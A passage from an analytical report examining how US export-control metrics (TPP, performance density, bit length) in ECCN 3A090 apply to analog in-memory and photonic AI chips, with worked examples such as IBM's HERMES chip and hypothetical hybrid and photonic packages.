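However, the note on multiple bit lengths can raise the TPP of these chips. The A100 doubles its speed when the numbers are half as long, so its TPP stays the same. A chip that builds each product from one-bit steps could run four times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, because multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16 one-bit products and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64. If it performed 300 TOPS at 8 bits, for a TPP of 2,400, it would perform 1,200 TOPS at 4 bits, for a TPP of 4,800. The exporter has to use the higher figure, even if customers mostly run the chip at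 8 bits.

An exporter with a hybrid chip may have to choose how to read the definition of TPP before anyone has settled the question. The instructions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* require a company using the NAC exception to state the item's TPP "as defined in 3A090" and its performance density, and to attach a data sheet or similar document. For the hybrid in the table, the company would have to enter either 320 or 5,120. At 320, the chip would fall outside 3A090 and the company would not need to notify anyone. A company in doubt can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

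### What applies to chips outside 3A090

Most AI chips not covered by 3A090 fall under 3A991.p, a lower tier that starts at 8 TOPS or a transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second. Since 2023, BIS has defined TOPS in 3A991.p as 2 × MacTOPS, summed over all processing units. The entry does not require a digital unit or use bit length, so the two main uncertainties about analog chips do not arise.

The 3A991.p limit is also very low. At two operations per MAC, seven of the 256-by-256 analog arrays from the section on the 2022 rule reach it with 9.2 TOPS, whereas 600 TOPS would take 458 of them. Almost any analog chip that could do serious AI work therefore falls under some entry on the control list.

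3A991.p still carries only anti-terrorism controls, which do not require a licence for China. A chip under 3A090.a needs a licence for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, among others. In November 2026, BIS extended this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, but exempted qualifying sales to US-headquartered companies there. Morrison Foerster lists 3A090 and 4A090 items, but not 3A991.p, among the items covered by the new control on data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely.

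Whether the hybrid chip in the table needs a licence depends on how "digital processing units" is read. If its TPP is 5,120, a sale to a data centre in Shanghai needs a licence. If its TPP is 320, the chip falls under 3A991.p, and the seller needs a licence only if the buyer or the intended use triggers a separate control.

A stricter rule applies only to foundries and packaging companies, and it can temporarily cover some analog chips. Under a note that BIS added to 3A090.a in January 2025, these companies must presume, when they export certain advanced logic chips, that the chips fall under 3A090.a and that their designer intends them for data centres. The presumption covers chips made with processes of 16/14 nanometres or below, and chips with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Many analog designs avoid the presumption because they use older processes,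 but a hybrid with a modern digital section might not.

The foundry can overcome the presumption by getting a data sheet or other attestation of the chip's TPP and performance density from a designer that BIS has approved or that meets BIS's conditions for authorisation. For a hybrid, this again raises the question of what to add up to get the TPP. The foundry can also overcome the presumption without a TPP figure if it or an approved packaging company attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and the packaging meets BIS's conditions. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are headquartered.

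The transistor count can also be too high for analog chips. The simpler of the two permitted methods multiplies the chip's area by the number of transistors the production process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a chip of 300 square millimetres counts as having 30 billion transistors, even if analog memory cells take up most of its area and it has far fewer. BIS lets the company correct this by estimating the true number from the design file, which at least gives an analog chip a figure that does not depend on what "digital" means.

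## Performance density and which chip area counts

Buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together be as powerful as a restricted one. BIS added performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, to deal with this.

Density helps because it stays the same when a designer divides a chip into smaller ones. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 600 square millimetres, which gives a density of 8. If the designer splits it into three equal chips, each has a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 200 square millimetres. Each still has a density of 8, so it falls under 3A090.a just as the original did.

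BIS could have simply lowered the TPP limit to 1,600. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks that officials probably wanted to, but that the lower limit would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips that the government did not want to control. Density separates newer chips from older ones, because a better manufacturing process fits more arithmetic into the same area. According to Shearman's *US Clarifies, Strengthens Restrictions on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023), BIS said at a briefing that it had dropped the 2022 limit on transfer rate because that rate was not the best measure of a chip's AI capacity.

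### The limits as chip sizes

The three density limits are 5.92, 3.2 and 1.6, and each applies only within a band of TPP. The table expresses these limits as areas in square millimetres and shows where a data-centre chip falls depending on its counted area.

| TPP | Paragraph a | Paragraph b | Outside 3A090 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,600 | Up to 270 | 270 to 500 | Above 500 |
| 2,000 | Up to 338 | 338 to 625 | Above 625 |
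| 2,400 | Up to 405 | 405 to 1,500 | Above 1,500 |
| 4,000 | Up to 676 | 676 to 2,500 | Above 2,500 |

The jump at 2,400 occurs because the 1.6 performance density limit starts there. Standard lithography machines print at most about 858 square millimetres at once, so an ordinary chip with a single die (one piece of silicon cut from a wafer) and a TPP of 2,400 or more cannot be large enough to fall below that limit. Only a package with several dies could be that large.

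Die size can determine whether a chip with a TPP below 2,400 falls under paragraph b. Nvidia's H20, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as designed mainly for export, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of 814 square millimetres. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is 2.9, both just under the limits. With the same performance on a 700-square-millimetre die, it would have fallen under paragraph b.

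The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) objected to the 5.92 limit on performance density. A data-centre chip above that limit can't use the Notified Advanced Computing exception even if its TPP is below 4,800, and the association saw no national-security or other logical reason for this. It pointed out that BIS leaves chips with the same TPP uncontrolled if they are not for data centres, which implies that BIS itself regards them as less powerful. The objection seems weak for GPUs, since small, dense chips are the ones worth buying in bulk. It is stronger for hardware whose density is a poor measure of how advanced it is.

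### Which area counts

Del Sozzo and colleagues define density as TPP divided by die area. That works for recent Nvidia GPUs, but BIS's definition is narrower. Under the technical notes to 3A090, the "applicable die area" is measured in square millimetres and "includes all die area of logic dies" made with a process node (a generation of manufacturing technology) "that uses a non-planar transistor architecture".

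In a planar transistor, the current flows through a flat channel in the silicon. When engineers shrank this design too far, electrons leaked, according to More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack*. The fin-shaped transistor, or FinFET, solved the problem by raising the channel above the surface and wrapping the gate, which switches the current, around three sides of it. CSET says non-planar processes are typically 16 nanometres or below. However, a process is non-planar because of the transistor's shape, and Intel was already making FinFETs at 22 nanometres.

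So the definition does count only logic dies from the more advanced processes, although "advanced" includes some that are now over a decade old. BIS answered several questions about it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023):

- Working memory on a logic die counts, because exporters must use the area of the whole die.
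- Separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory do not count, because they are memory and not logic.
- If a company stacks logic dies on top of one another, the area of every level counts.
- Chiplets, which are small dies that share a package, count only if they have non-planar transistors.

BIS did not explain why it left out planar dies. It probably did so because a company could otherwise halve an advanced chip's performance density by adding a large, cheap die from an old process.

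It is less clear whether an analog die counts as a "logic die". Another Commerce Department regulation, in eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, covers any "digital or analog logic semiconductor" of the 28-nanometre generation or older. The department evidently accepts that logic can be analog, but this definition serves a different purpose, so it is only weak evidence. Analog in-memory chips are harder to classify because the same cells store the weights and multiply by them. BIS's reason for excluding high-bandwidth memory does not apply to a die that does most of the arithmetic, so a FinFET die of this kind should probably count. Its maker would usually want it counted, since a larger counted area means a lower performance density.

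### When the counted area is zero

Many analog and photonic chips use planar processes throughout, because their designers often need special memory cells or optical components that older processes offer, and gain less from smaller transistors than GPU designers do. An entirely planar chip has an applicable die area of zero, so its performance density is TPP divided by zero.

Performance density affects whether 3A090 applies only when a chip's TPP is at least 1,600 but below 4,800. At 4,800 or more, 3A090 applies at any density, and below 1,600 it never applies. Suppose an analog chip for data centres has a single planar die of 800 square millimetres and performs 400 TOPS on 8-bit inputs. If its analog core counts toward TPP, which is uncertain (see the previous section), its TPP is 3,200.

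| Reading | Density | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chip has no density, so it meets no density limit | None | Outside 3A090 |
| Division by zero gives infinity | Infinite | Paragraph a |
| Ignore the density limits and apply the TPP limits beside them | Not used | Paragraphs a and b at once |
| Count the whole die despite the definition | 4.0 | Paragraph b |

"The TPP test alone" could also mean applying only the 4,800 limit, which gives the same result as the first reading.

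The first reading is the best one, because paragraph a.2 covers chips "having" a density of 5.92 or more and this chip has no density. The second would treat a chip made entirely with old technology as more advanced than any existing GPU, though it has some mathematical appeal because density grows without limit as the counted area shrinks. The third puts the chip into two paragraphs that BIS wrote to be mutually exclusive, and the fourth contradicts the definition.

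BIS's stated purposes support the same conclusion. BIS wrote in reply to a comment that its 2022 controls were meant for key items that Chinese companies need and that China does not make itself. Planar manufacturing does not fit that description, although a particular analog design might. The 2025 presumption for foundries also excludes chips that are both planar and above 16/14 nanometres. It would have been odd for BIS to exempt these chips from its main check on foundry exports if it had regarded them as infinitely dense.

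None of this is an official answer. BIS's 2023 FAQs cover packages that mix planar and non-planar dies, but not chips with only planar dies. The gap probably never came up for GPUs. Nvidia's M40, a planar data-centre GPU from 2015, performs about 7 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 224. BIS may not have considered that a planar chip could reach 1,600.

BIS's area-based limit on high-bandwidth memory avoids this problem. As Del Sozzo and colleagues describe it, the limit divides a memory's bandwidth by the area of the package or stack, which is never zero, whatever transistors the maker uses.

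Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) notes that BIS's advisory opinions are not binding as such but give the agency's official position. It adds that a company that wants to rely on an FAQ should confirm it with BIS first. Until someone asks for an opinion, two companies with nearly identical planar chips could reach opposite conclusions. The Semiconductor Industry Association has complained in general about companies reaching different conclusions, because the more cautious company loses sales to the bolder one.

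### A photonic die with a small control die

Photonic processors often come as several dies in one package, which creates the opposite problem. The light passes through a large die made with an old process, while the converters and digital circuits sit on a smaller die made with a newer one. Mixed packages are also becoming more common among ordinary chips, according to *From Gate All Around to Complementary FETs*, an article by the chip-design software company Synopsys.

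A hypothetical package has a planar photonic die of 600 square millimetres and a FinFET control die of 50 square millimetres. Together the dies perform 250 TOPS on 8-bit inputs, which gives a TPP of 2,000 if the optical operations count.

| Area counted | Square millimetres | Density | Result for a data-centre chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control die only, as BIS defines it | 50 | 40 | Paragraph a |
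| Photonic die only | 600 | 3.33 | Paragraph b |
| Both dies | 650 | 3.08 | Outside 3A090 |
| Neither, if the control die is also planar | 0 | Undefined | Outside 3A090, on the best reading |

Calculated correctly, this package's performance density is 40. Nvidia's H100 has a density of about 19, but nearly eight times the package's TPP. The photonic package is not twice as advanced as an H100 in any useful sense. Its density is higher because light does the multiplying on a die whose area the definition excludes, while the area that counts belongs to a die that does little of the multiplying.

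The maker could lower the density in two ways, both strange. It could enlarge the control die to more than 338 square millimetres to take the package out of paragraph a, or to more than 625 to take it out of the entry altogether. It could fill the extra space with memory, which counts towards the area and which photonic processors need a lot of. Or it could move the control die to a planar process. The package would then no longer have a performance density and, on the best reading, would drop out of 3A090, even if it performed as before. In practice, the older process would make the converters slower or less efficient.

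CSET says that exporters should calculate TPP and density at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board, because the regulations define an integrated circuit very broadly. On that view, the photonic die and the control die count as one item even if they sit in separate packages on one board. That reading would also block, or at least complicate, the previous section's idea of moving a digital processor to a separate chip.

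The result can also change during manufacturing. A photonic die shipped from the foundry by itself has no counted area and perhaps no digital processing unit. Once a packaging company joins it to the control die, the package has a performance density of 40. A licence requirement could therefore apply to the finished package but not to the photonic die, which does nearly all of the multiplying.

Outsiders often cannot check the performance density of even ordinary chips. CSET analysed more than 100 chips and could not calculate the density of some because it could not find their die area. Exporters with this problem can authorise BIS to ask the manufacturer. Checking a photonic package would require the area and manufacturing process of each die, which a data sheet is even less likely to give.

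### Whether density means the same thing for optics

Performance density in digital chips rises mostly because transistors shrink. Optical components cannot shrink in the same way, because a channel that guides light has to be roughly as wide as the light's wavelength inside the material. In silicon, that width is about half a micrometre, and an interferometer built from such channels is often at least 100 micrometres long. Neighbouring transistors in an advanced chip are about 0.05 micrometres apart.

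A photonic designer can raise performance in other ways. For example, a grid of 64 by 64 optical elements, each taking up 0.02 square millimetres, would cover 82 square millimetres. This example counts one MAC per element for each new set of inputs, which is debatable. With 8-bit inputs that change a billion times a second, the grid would perform 8.2 TOPS and have a TPP of 66. If its whole area counted, its performance density would be 0.8. With inputs that change ten billion times a second, the density would be 8, even though the optical elements are the same size and the manufacturing process may be the same. Sending several wavelengths through the grid at once could raise the density further.

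Counting the photonic area would therefore give every chip a performance density, but that figure would mostly reflect the speed of the modulators and detectors. TPP already includes that speed, so dividing by area would add little information about how advanced the chip is.

Area is also a poor guide to cost. A square millimetre from a leading process costs several times as much as one from an old process, and few companies can make it. A GPU with high performance density gets more computing out of each expensive wafer and, as CSET notes, usually saves energy as well. For a photonic processor, the lasers, converters and packaging can easily matter more to the cost than the size of the optical die. A buyer might not care that the die is four times as large as another company's if the finished systems cost the same and use the same power.

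One could defend BIS's ratio on different grounds, though BIS has not done so. For a mixed package, the ratio measures how much computing a company gets from each square millimetre of advanced silicon. A country cut off from leading foundries would value a design that needs very little of that silicon, so a density of 40 is a reasonable warning sign by that standard. But such a country would most value a photonic or analog processor that needed no advanced silicon, and the ratio could not be calculated for that processor because there would be no advanced silicon area to divide by.

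## Bit length when the numbers are voltages and currents

TPP and performance density are both proportional to bit length, so scoring a chip at 8 bits instead of 4 doubles both figures. If 3A090 does cover analog cores, the exporter has to determine a bit length for voltages and conductances, and since 2023 there has been no fixed factor of 8 to use instead.

Real circuits are noisy, so a voltage has a limited number of distinguishable levels, and that number can be stated in bits. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains that an idealised analog machine could solve problems that no digital computer can, because a single exact real number carries unbounded information. The machine loses this advantage once it has to tolerate small disturbances. An analog chip handles several noisy quantities in a row, each with its own number of distinguishable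 levels.

### Five candidates

An exporter could put forward at least five figures as the bit length:

- the resolution of the input converter
- the number of levels that a memory cell can hold, which limits the weights
- the resolution of the output converter
- the effective number of bits, meaning the precision left in the result after noise and distortion
- the precision of a digital chip that would give equally accurate results

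BIS's definition fairly clearly excludes the output converter, because it counts only the longest input to the multiplication. In an analog multiplication, the inputs are the signal from the input converter and the weight in the cell. These fit the wording best, and the exporter would use the longer of the two. The last two candidates fit less well because they describe results. They still matter, because a circuit may reliably distinguish only 16 of a signal's 256 nominal levels, and a company could reasonably argue that only those 16 count.

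### One dot product, step by step

The first row of the toy product, (2 × 5) + (1 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 15, shows where precision is lost. Suppose inputs run from 0 to 7, which takes 3 bits, and weights from 0 to 3, which takes 2. The steps below use invented numbers but follow the design in *ALPINE*, by Klein, Boybat and colleagues, for phase-change memory, which uses a material that conducts better when crystalline than when disordered.

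1. The input converter turns 5, 2 and 1 into voltage pulses lasting 5, 2 and 1 nanoseconds. A 3-bit converter can do this exactly. A 2-bit converter has only four durations to choose from and would have to round.
2. Each pulse drives a current through a cell. The cells should have conductances of 2, 1 and 3, but the programming circuit only gets close, with 2.1, 0.9 and 3.1. The cells therefore pass charges of 10.5, 1.8 and 3.1 units.
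3. The charges add up to 15.4 on the shared wire. Random noise adds another 0.2, which makes 15.6.
4. The output converter measures the total. The largest possible result is 63, so an exact answer needs 6 bits. A 4-bit converter covers the same range in steps of 4 and reads 16.

The errors in the second step have no digital equivalent. A digital chip with 2-bit weights rounds each weight once and then stores exactly the same number for years. The conductance of a phase-change cell drifts downward after programming, so the chip's precision depends partly on how long ago it was programmed. Each cell drifts at a slightly different rate, so rescaling all the results together corrects only part of the error.

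Output converters lose more precision in larger arrays. *Comprehending In-memory Computing Trends via Proper Benchmarking* (Shanbhag and Roy, 2022) estimates the length of a full result as the input bits plus the weight bits plus log₂ N, where N is the number of products in the sum. With 8-bit inputs, 4-bit weights and 256 rows, the full result is 20 bits long. The chips and designs discussed below use 8-bit or 12-bit output converters, so they drop the lowest digits of the sum or cut off its rarest values.

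### Effective number of bits

Engineers measure how good a converter really is by its effective number of bits (ENOB):

ENOB = (SINAD − 1.76) / 6.02

SINAD, the signal-to-noise-and-distortion ratio, is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of everything else in the output, expressed in decibels. The constants 6.02 and 1.76 come from an ideal converter whose only error is rounding. If its steps have a height of q, the rounding error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −q/2 and q/2, and its mean square is q²/12. A sine wave that fills the range of an n-bit converter has a mean square of 4ⁿq²/8. Dividing the sine wave's mean square by the error's gives 1.5 × 4ⁿ, which is 6.02n + 1.76 decibels, and solving for n gives the formula.

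A converter sold as 8-bit might have a signal-to-noise-and-distortion ratio (SINAD) of 38 decibels. Its effective number of bits (ENOB) is then (38 − 1.76) / 6.02, or about 6, so the last two bits of each reading are mostly noise.

Each extra effective bit requires about 6 decibels more signal-to-noise ratio, which means halving the noise. *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference* (Murmann, 2021) explains that thermal noise falls only with the square root of capacitance, so where thermal noise dominates, another bit takes four times the capacitance and four times the energy. According to Murmann, analog arithmetic can typically beat digital only below 8 bits.

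If an analog chip's bit length is taken to be its ENOB, it depends heavily on the test signal. Murmann considers a sum of 256 products, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The result can be anything from 0 to 256, but it usually lies within about 8 of 128. If the noise is one unit, the array has an ENOB of 6.2 when measured with a sine wave that fills the whole range. The same formula gives 2.7 when the signal is the spread of actual results. BIS has not specified a test.

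Shanbhag and Roy use the second approach. They divide the spread of the correct results by the spread of the errors and call the result compute SNR (signal-to-noise ratio). In 2022 they wrote that no papers on in-memory chips reported this ratio alongside energy efficiency in their comparison tables, and called the omission a "glaring weakness". An outsider trying to calculate TPP from effective bits would therefore often have lacked the necessary measurement.

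*AACIM* does report an error figure for its 28-nanometre array, a root-mean-square error below 1.17%. If that is a percentage of the full output range, the sine-wave formula gives an ENOB of at least 4.6. The array stores 4-bit weights as analog voltages. Its inputs and outputs are also analog, so it has no converters, which are two of the five candidates.

### TPP for IBM's HERMES chip

A chip that IBM researchers built and measured shows how much the result can depend on the choice of candidate bit length. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes the HERMES Project Chip, which measures 12 by 12 millimetres and has 64 analog cores. Each core stores 256 by 256 weights and has its own converters.

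The chip can multiply in two modes. The fast mode handles every combination of positive and negative numbers in one pass and reaches a peak of 63.1 TOPS. The accurate mode takes a separate pass for each combination of signs and reaches 16.1 TOPS. The team ran all its experiments in the accurate mode.

The last column of the table scales the fast mode up to a die of 814 square millimetres, the size of Nvidia's H20. It assumes that performance grows in proportion to area, which is optimistic.

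| Source of the bit length | Bits | TPP, fast mode | TPP, accurate mode | TPP of an 814 mm² version, fast mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input converter | 8 | 505 | 129 | 2,854 |
| Levels per weight | About 5 | 316 | 81 | 1,783 |
| Output converter | 12 | 757 | 193 | 4,280 |
| Effective number of bits | Not reported | – | – | – |
| Equivalent digital weights | 3 to 4 | 189 to 252 | 48 to 64 | 1,070 to 1,427 |

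The 5-bit figure is a rough calculation. With two devices per weight, the conductance can range from −160 to 160 units on the converter's scale, and programming stops once it is within 5 units of the target, which leaves room for about 32 levels, or 5 bits. Klein and colleagues also show 32 levels for a phase-change device.

HERMES has a TPP far below 1,600 at every candidate bit length, so the choice makes no legal difference for the real chip, but it would for the larger version. The chip uses a 14-nanometre process, which is almost certainly non-planar, so its whole area counts toward performance density. At 8 bits, the larger version would have a density of 3.5 and fall under paragraph b of 3A090 if its maker sold it for data centres. At 5 bits, its TPP would still be above 1,600, but its density would be only 2.2, which would put it outside the entry. It would also be outside at 3 or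 4 bits. Its TPP would be below 4,800 at every candidate bit length.

The best answer for HERMES is 505, because the inputs have 8 bits and BIS asks for the highest theoretically possible rate. That is the rate of the fast mode, even though the researchers left making that mode precise for later. The low figures in the last row of the table are misleading if read as bit lengths. Le Gallo and colleagues found that HERMES was about as precise as a digital chip with 8-bit inputs and outputs and 3- or 4-bit weights. BIS would score that digital chip at 8 bits, because the longer value counts and the inputs are longer than the weights. Applied consistently, the "equivalent digital chip" test therefore also gives 8 bits for HERMES.

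This would not work for every design. Klein and colleagues report that multiplication in phase-change memory is comparable to digital arithmetic with 4-bit inputs and weights, or 8-bit with improved devices. The digital equivalent of the less precise version would be a 4-bit chip, even though the analog chip's converters have 8 bits.

One could also define equivalence by how well the chip runs a neural network, but that measures the network more than the chip. On CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition test, HERMES classified 92.81% of images correctly, against 93.67% for the same network in software. When it captioned photographs, its scores were essentially the same as the software's. If that software used 32-bit numbers, the captioning test would make HERMES a 32-bit chip with a TPP above 2,000. The test actually shows that captioning tolerates a lot of noise, at least after the researchers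 had trained the network with noise added to its weights.

HERMES also has digital circuits that correct the analog results using 16-bit multiply-accumulate units. Each core has at least four of these units, for a total of at least 256. If 256 units run at a billion cycles per second, their combined TPP is about 8. An exporter who counted only digital units would report little more than that.

### Bit slicing

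A chip with imprecise cells can still produce precise products by working on a few digits at a time, a method called bit slicing. To multiply 13 by 11 with circuits that can handle only 2-bit numbers, one splits each number into two pieces: 13 is 3 × 4 + 1, and 11 is 2 × 4 + 3. Four small multiplications then give the answer:

(3 × 2) × 16 + (3 × 3) × 4 + (1 × 2) × 4 + (1 × 3) = 96 + 36 + 8 + 3 = 143

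The analog array does the small multiplications, and a digital circuit multiplies the results by 16 or 4 and adds them. Murmann describes a processor that splits both the weights and the inputs into single bits. It stores each bit of a weight in its own column and performs one conversion per column at every step.

Higher precision reduces throughput. The TPP halves each time the precision doubles, as it does for a digital in-memory chip that works in one-bit steps. A chip that performs 6,400 trillion one-bit operations per second has a TPP of 1,600 at 4 bits and 800 at 8 bits.

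The exporter has to use the highest TPP among the bit lengths the chip is designed for, so the result depends on what "designed for" includes. Taken as a one-bit machine, this chip has a TPP of 6,400 and falls under 3A090.a whatever its area. That figure is probably right if customers can run networks of one-bit numbers on it. But if the chip always combines its one-bit steps into 8-bit products before outputting a result, 800 seems right, because the steps are an internal detail, like the individual logic gates inside a multiplier, which a GPU maker doesn't report either. A later software update could complicate this by giving customers access to a shorter bit length that the chip could always have run.

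Bit slicing also amplifies some errors. In the example, an error of one unit in 3 × 2 changes the answer by 16. Le Gallo and colleagues note that chips with one weight bit per device sometimes activate as few as four rows at a time to keep such errors small, which lowers throughput further. A peak figure that assumes all rows work at once would be too high for these chips, unless they also have a mode that runs all rows at once and tolerates larger errors.

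Negative numbers can multiply the passes in a similar way. Bowen, Regev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analog, In-memory Compute Architectures for Artificial Intelligence* that a device which can store only positive weights has to do the calculation twice and subtract. The throughput of HERMES's two modes differs by nearly a factor of four for much the same reason. Completed multiplications are the better unit to count, because they are what a customer gets and what BIS counts for a digital chip. Counting every physical pass instead would bring the accurate mode back to about 64 TOPS.

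Ulmann and colleagues, including Zhong Sun of Peking University, discuss resistive-memory circuits that solve equations to high precision by combining bit slicing with iterative refinement, which repeatedly corrects a rough answer. Suppose a circuit's answers are always 10% too low. For 3x = 7, it first gives 2.1. Since 3 × 2.1 is 6.3, 0.7 is left over, and solving 3x = 0.7 on the same circuit gives 0.21. Adding this gives 2.31, and another round gives 2.331. Each round adds a correct decimal digit, even though the circuit's own error stays at 10%.

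For such a solver, neither the circuit's precision nor the answer's precision is an obvious choice of bit length. A more basic problem for TPP is that the circuit settles on its answer through feedback, not through a sequence of multiply-accumulates (MACs). Only the checking step, 3 × 2.1, is clearly a MAC, so TPP would count that step and omit the work of solving.

### Why array-level figures do not give a chip's TPP

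Papers on analog computing often lead with efficiencies of thousands of TOPS per watt. *AACIM*, for instance, has 2,785 TOPS per watt in its title. Naively multiplying this by the 300 watts of a large accelerator and by 4 bits gives a TPP of 3.3 million, more than 200 times that of an H100.

That calculation is wrong because the figure describes a macro, a single array with the circuits immediately around it. This macro multiplies a list of 64 numbers by a 64-by-32 table, which takes 2,048 MACs, or 4,096 operations. Assuming it does this every 10 nanoseconds, it would perform 0.41 TOPS and have a TPP of 1.6 at 4 bits. A chip would need about a thousand of these arrays to reach a TPP of 1,600. It would also need memory, wiring, digital circuits and probably converters, all of which take up area and power.

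Shanbhag and Roy found that arrays lose much of their efficiency advantage over digital hardware when designers combine them into a processor. They compared more than 50 publications, mainly on arrays made from SRAM, the ordinary working memory on a chip. The best SRAM array was about 17 times as efficient as the best digital accelerator, but the best multi-array processor was only about 3 times as efficient as a comparable digital one. Most of the processor papers also reported array figures at a particular level of sparsity, where the chip saves work on zeros. BIS excludes that kind of speedup from TPP.

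Performance figures per square millimetre can be misleading even when they come from a complete chip. Le Gallo and colleagues report 1.55 TOPS per square millimetre for HERMES in the fast mode. Multiplied by the chip's full area of 144 square millimetres, that gives 223 TOPS, about three and a half times the measured peak, so the density figure evidently leaves out much of the chip.

Some figures already include the bit length, so multiplying by it again overstates the TPP. To compare arrays of different precision, Shanbhag and Roy multiply the number of operations by the bit lengths of both the input and the weight, so an 8-bit by 8-bit operation counts as 64. The SRAM arrays in their survey averaged 11.5 TOPS on this scale. If these were all 8-bit operations, the real rate would be 0.18 TOPS and the TPP 1.4. Mistaking 11.5 for an ordinary rating and multiplying it by 8 would give a TPP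 of 92.

### Who gains when the maker supplies the numbers

The Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that a chip's peak rate is the one in the maker's brochure, but it has no similar presumption for bit length. This hardly matters for a GPU, because programmers have to know the number format to use the chip. An analog chip, however, can have an 8-bit interface and compute with much less precision. In the system that Klein and colleagues simulated, software writes 8-bit weights to a type of cell that has demonstrated 32 levels, equivalent to 5 bits.

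Suppose a company sells a chip with that design, rated at 200 TOPS and using the less precise cells. Its TPP is exactly 1,600 based on its converters, 1,000 based on its cell levels, and 800 based on the equivalent digital arithmetic. The company could truthfully advertise either "8-bit inputs and outputs" or "4-bit equivalent precision". The first would usually impress customers more, but the company's export department would prefer the second because it implies a lower TPP.

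Most analog companies will probably claim the 8 bits that customers want, because chips as small as HERMES are far below the limits and the companies lose nothing by it. They have a reason to understate precision only near 1,600 or 4,800. There, the rule favours a company that quotes its chip's effective precision over a competitor that quotes the precision of its converters, even if the two chips are identical. It also favours a company that advertises only its slow, accurate mode. BIS asks for the theoretical maximum, but an outsider with only the brochure may never learn that a faster mode exists.

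A 4-bit label helps the seller if the chip can multiply 8-bit numbers at full speed, because the calculated TPP is then half the real value. If the chip instead works at 4 bits and uses bit slicing to reach 8, its TPP is higher at 4 bits than at 8, so the 4-bit label gives the correct score.

Independent testing would help, and the Bureau of Industry and Security already requires it for case-by-case review of exports to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a laboratory must confirm the chip's figures, including TPP. The laboratory may test a sample of each batch, but it must choose the sample itself and may not have a financial interest in any party to the sale. The exporter must also state the chip's peak power consumption at maximum TPP and explain any changes to its specifications since launch.

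A laboratory could measure an analog chip's speed and the size of its errors, but it could not confirm a TPP until BIS decided which of the five figures is the bit length. A company that has scored its own chip at 800 also has no reason to apply for a licence under 3A090, so the chip would never reach the laboratory.

Foundries may face the question of bit length sooner than licensing officers do, because the presumption that a chip they make falls under 3A090.a applies at 14 nanometres. For HERMES itself, a foundry that packages the chip in a suitable location could overcome the presumption with the transistor count. Even at an assumed 50 million transistors per square millimetre, the chip would have only 7.2 billion, far below the limit of 30 billion. At the same density, the 814-square-millimetre version would have about 41 billion. Unless a count from the design file was below the limit,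 the foundry would have to rely on the designer's TPP, which depends on the designer's choice of bit length.

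## Photonic matrix multipliers and what counts as an optical operation

To calculate TPP, an exporter needs a MAC rate as well as a bit length. A photonic processor has no separate multiplier circuits to count, so the exporter must infer the number of MACs from its inputs and outputs. This works fairly well for chips with programmable weights. For lenses and other fixed optics, the count can vary by a factor of 20,000, depending on which digital calculation is used for comparison.

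### Matrices on a chip

Most photonic AI processors guide light through narrow channels on a chip. Some use a mesh of interferometers, each of which mixes two beams, and a heater or a voltage controls how much light leaves through each exit. Others use a grid of modulators or ring-shaped filters, with one component for each weight. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes meshes as more flexible and rings as more compact but sensitive to temperature.

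The same formula gives the throughput of all these designs:

Operations per second = 2 × rows × columns × update rate × wavelengths

The update rate is how many times per second new inputs enter the matrix. Wavelengths matter because several colours of light can pass through the same components at once, each carrying its own inputs.

The chip in *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (2026) has two inputs and four wavelengths, and each channel takes 60 billion new values per second. With one output per wavelength, the formula gives 2 × 2 × 1 × 60 billion × 4, or 0.96 TOPS, matching the paper's figure. TPP would use this full speed, although the chip was less accurate at it. It classified only 83.3% of examples correctly in Iris, a small standard dataset of flower measurements, compared with 93.3% at half the speed or less.

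*Parallel convolution processing using an integrated photonic tensor core* (2020) points out that the matrix itself is passive, so only the modulators that write the inputs and the detectors that read the results limit the update rate. The converters behind them matter just as much, because a modulator that can switch 50 billion times a second needs a circuit that can supply 50 billion numbers a second. *Scalable intensity-based photonic matrix-vector multiplication processor using single-wavelength time-division-multiplexed signals* (2025) projects 28 TOPS for a design with 128 channels and 110-gigahertz modulators, but the chip the team tested had 32 channels and far slower modulators that work by heating.

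One could also count the operations each optical component performs. McMahon (2023), in *The physics of optical computing*, notes that a simple coupler, which splits light equally between two outputs, arguably performs two multiplications and two additions. But the number of components can be a poor measure of useful work. The mesh in *LightIN* has 40 programmable units and multiplies by a 4-by-4 matrix, which has 16 weights. A digital chip would need 16 MACs for the same calculation, so 16 is the better count.

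### Optics in open space

In free-space optics, light travels through air or glass instead of channels on a chip. A typical machine has three parts, which *Analog Photonics Computing for Information Processing, Inference and Optimisation* (Stroev and Berloff, 2023) calls the input, processing and output planes. A spatial light modulator, which is a screen with adjustable pixels, encodes the inputs in a beam of light. Lenses or holograms then process the beam, and a camera records the result.

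These machines can handle large matrices, but often slowly. McMahon cites two setups in which about 500,000 pixels each perform one multiplication per pass of light. If the input screen refreshed 1,000 times a second, such a setup would reach only 0.001 TOPS.

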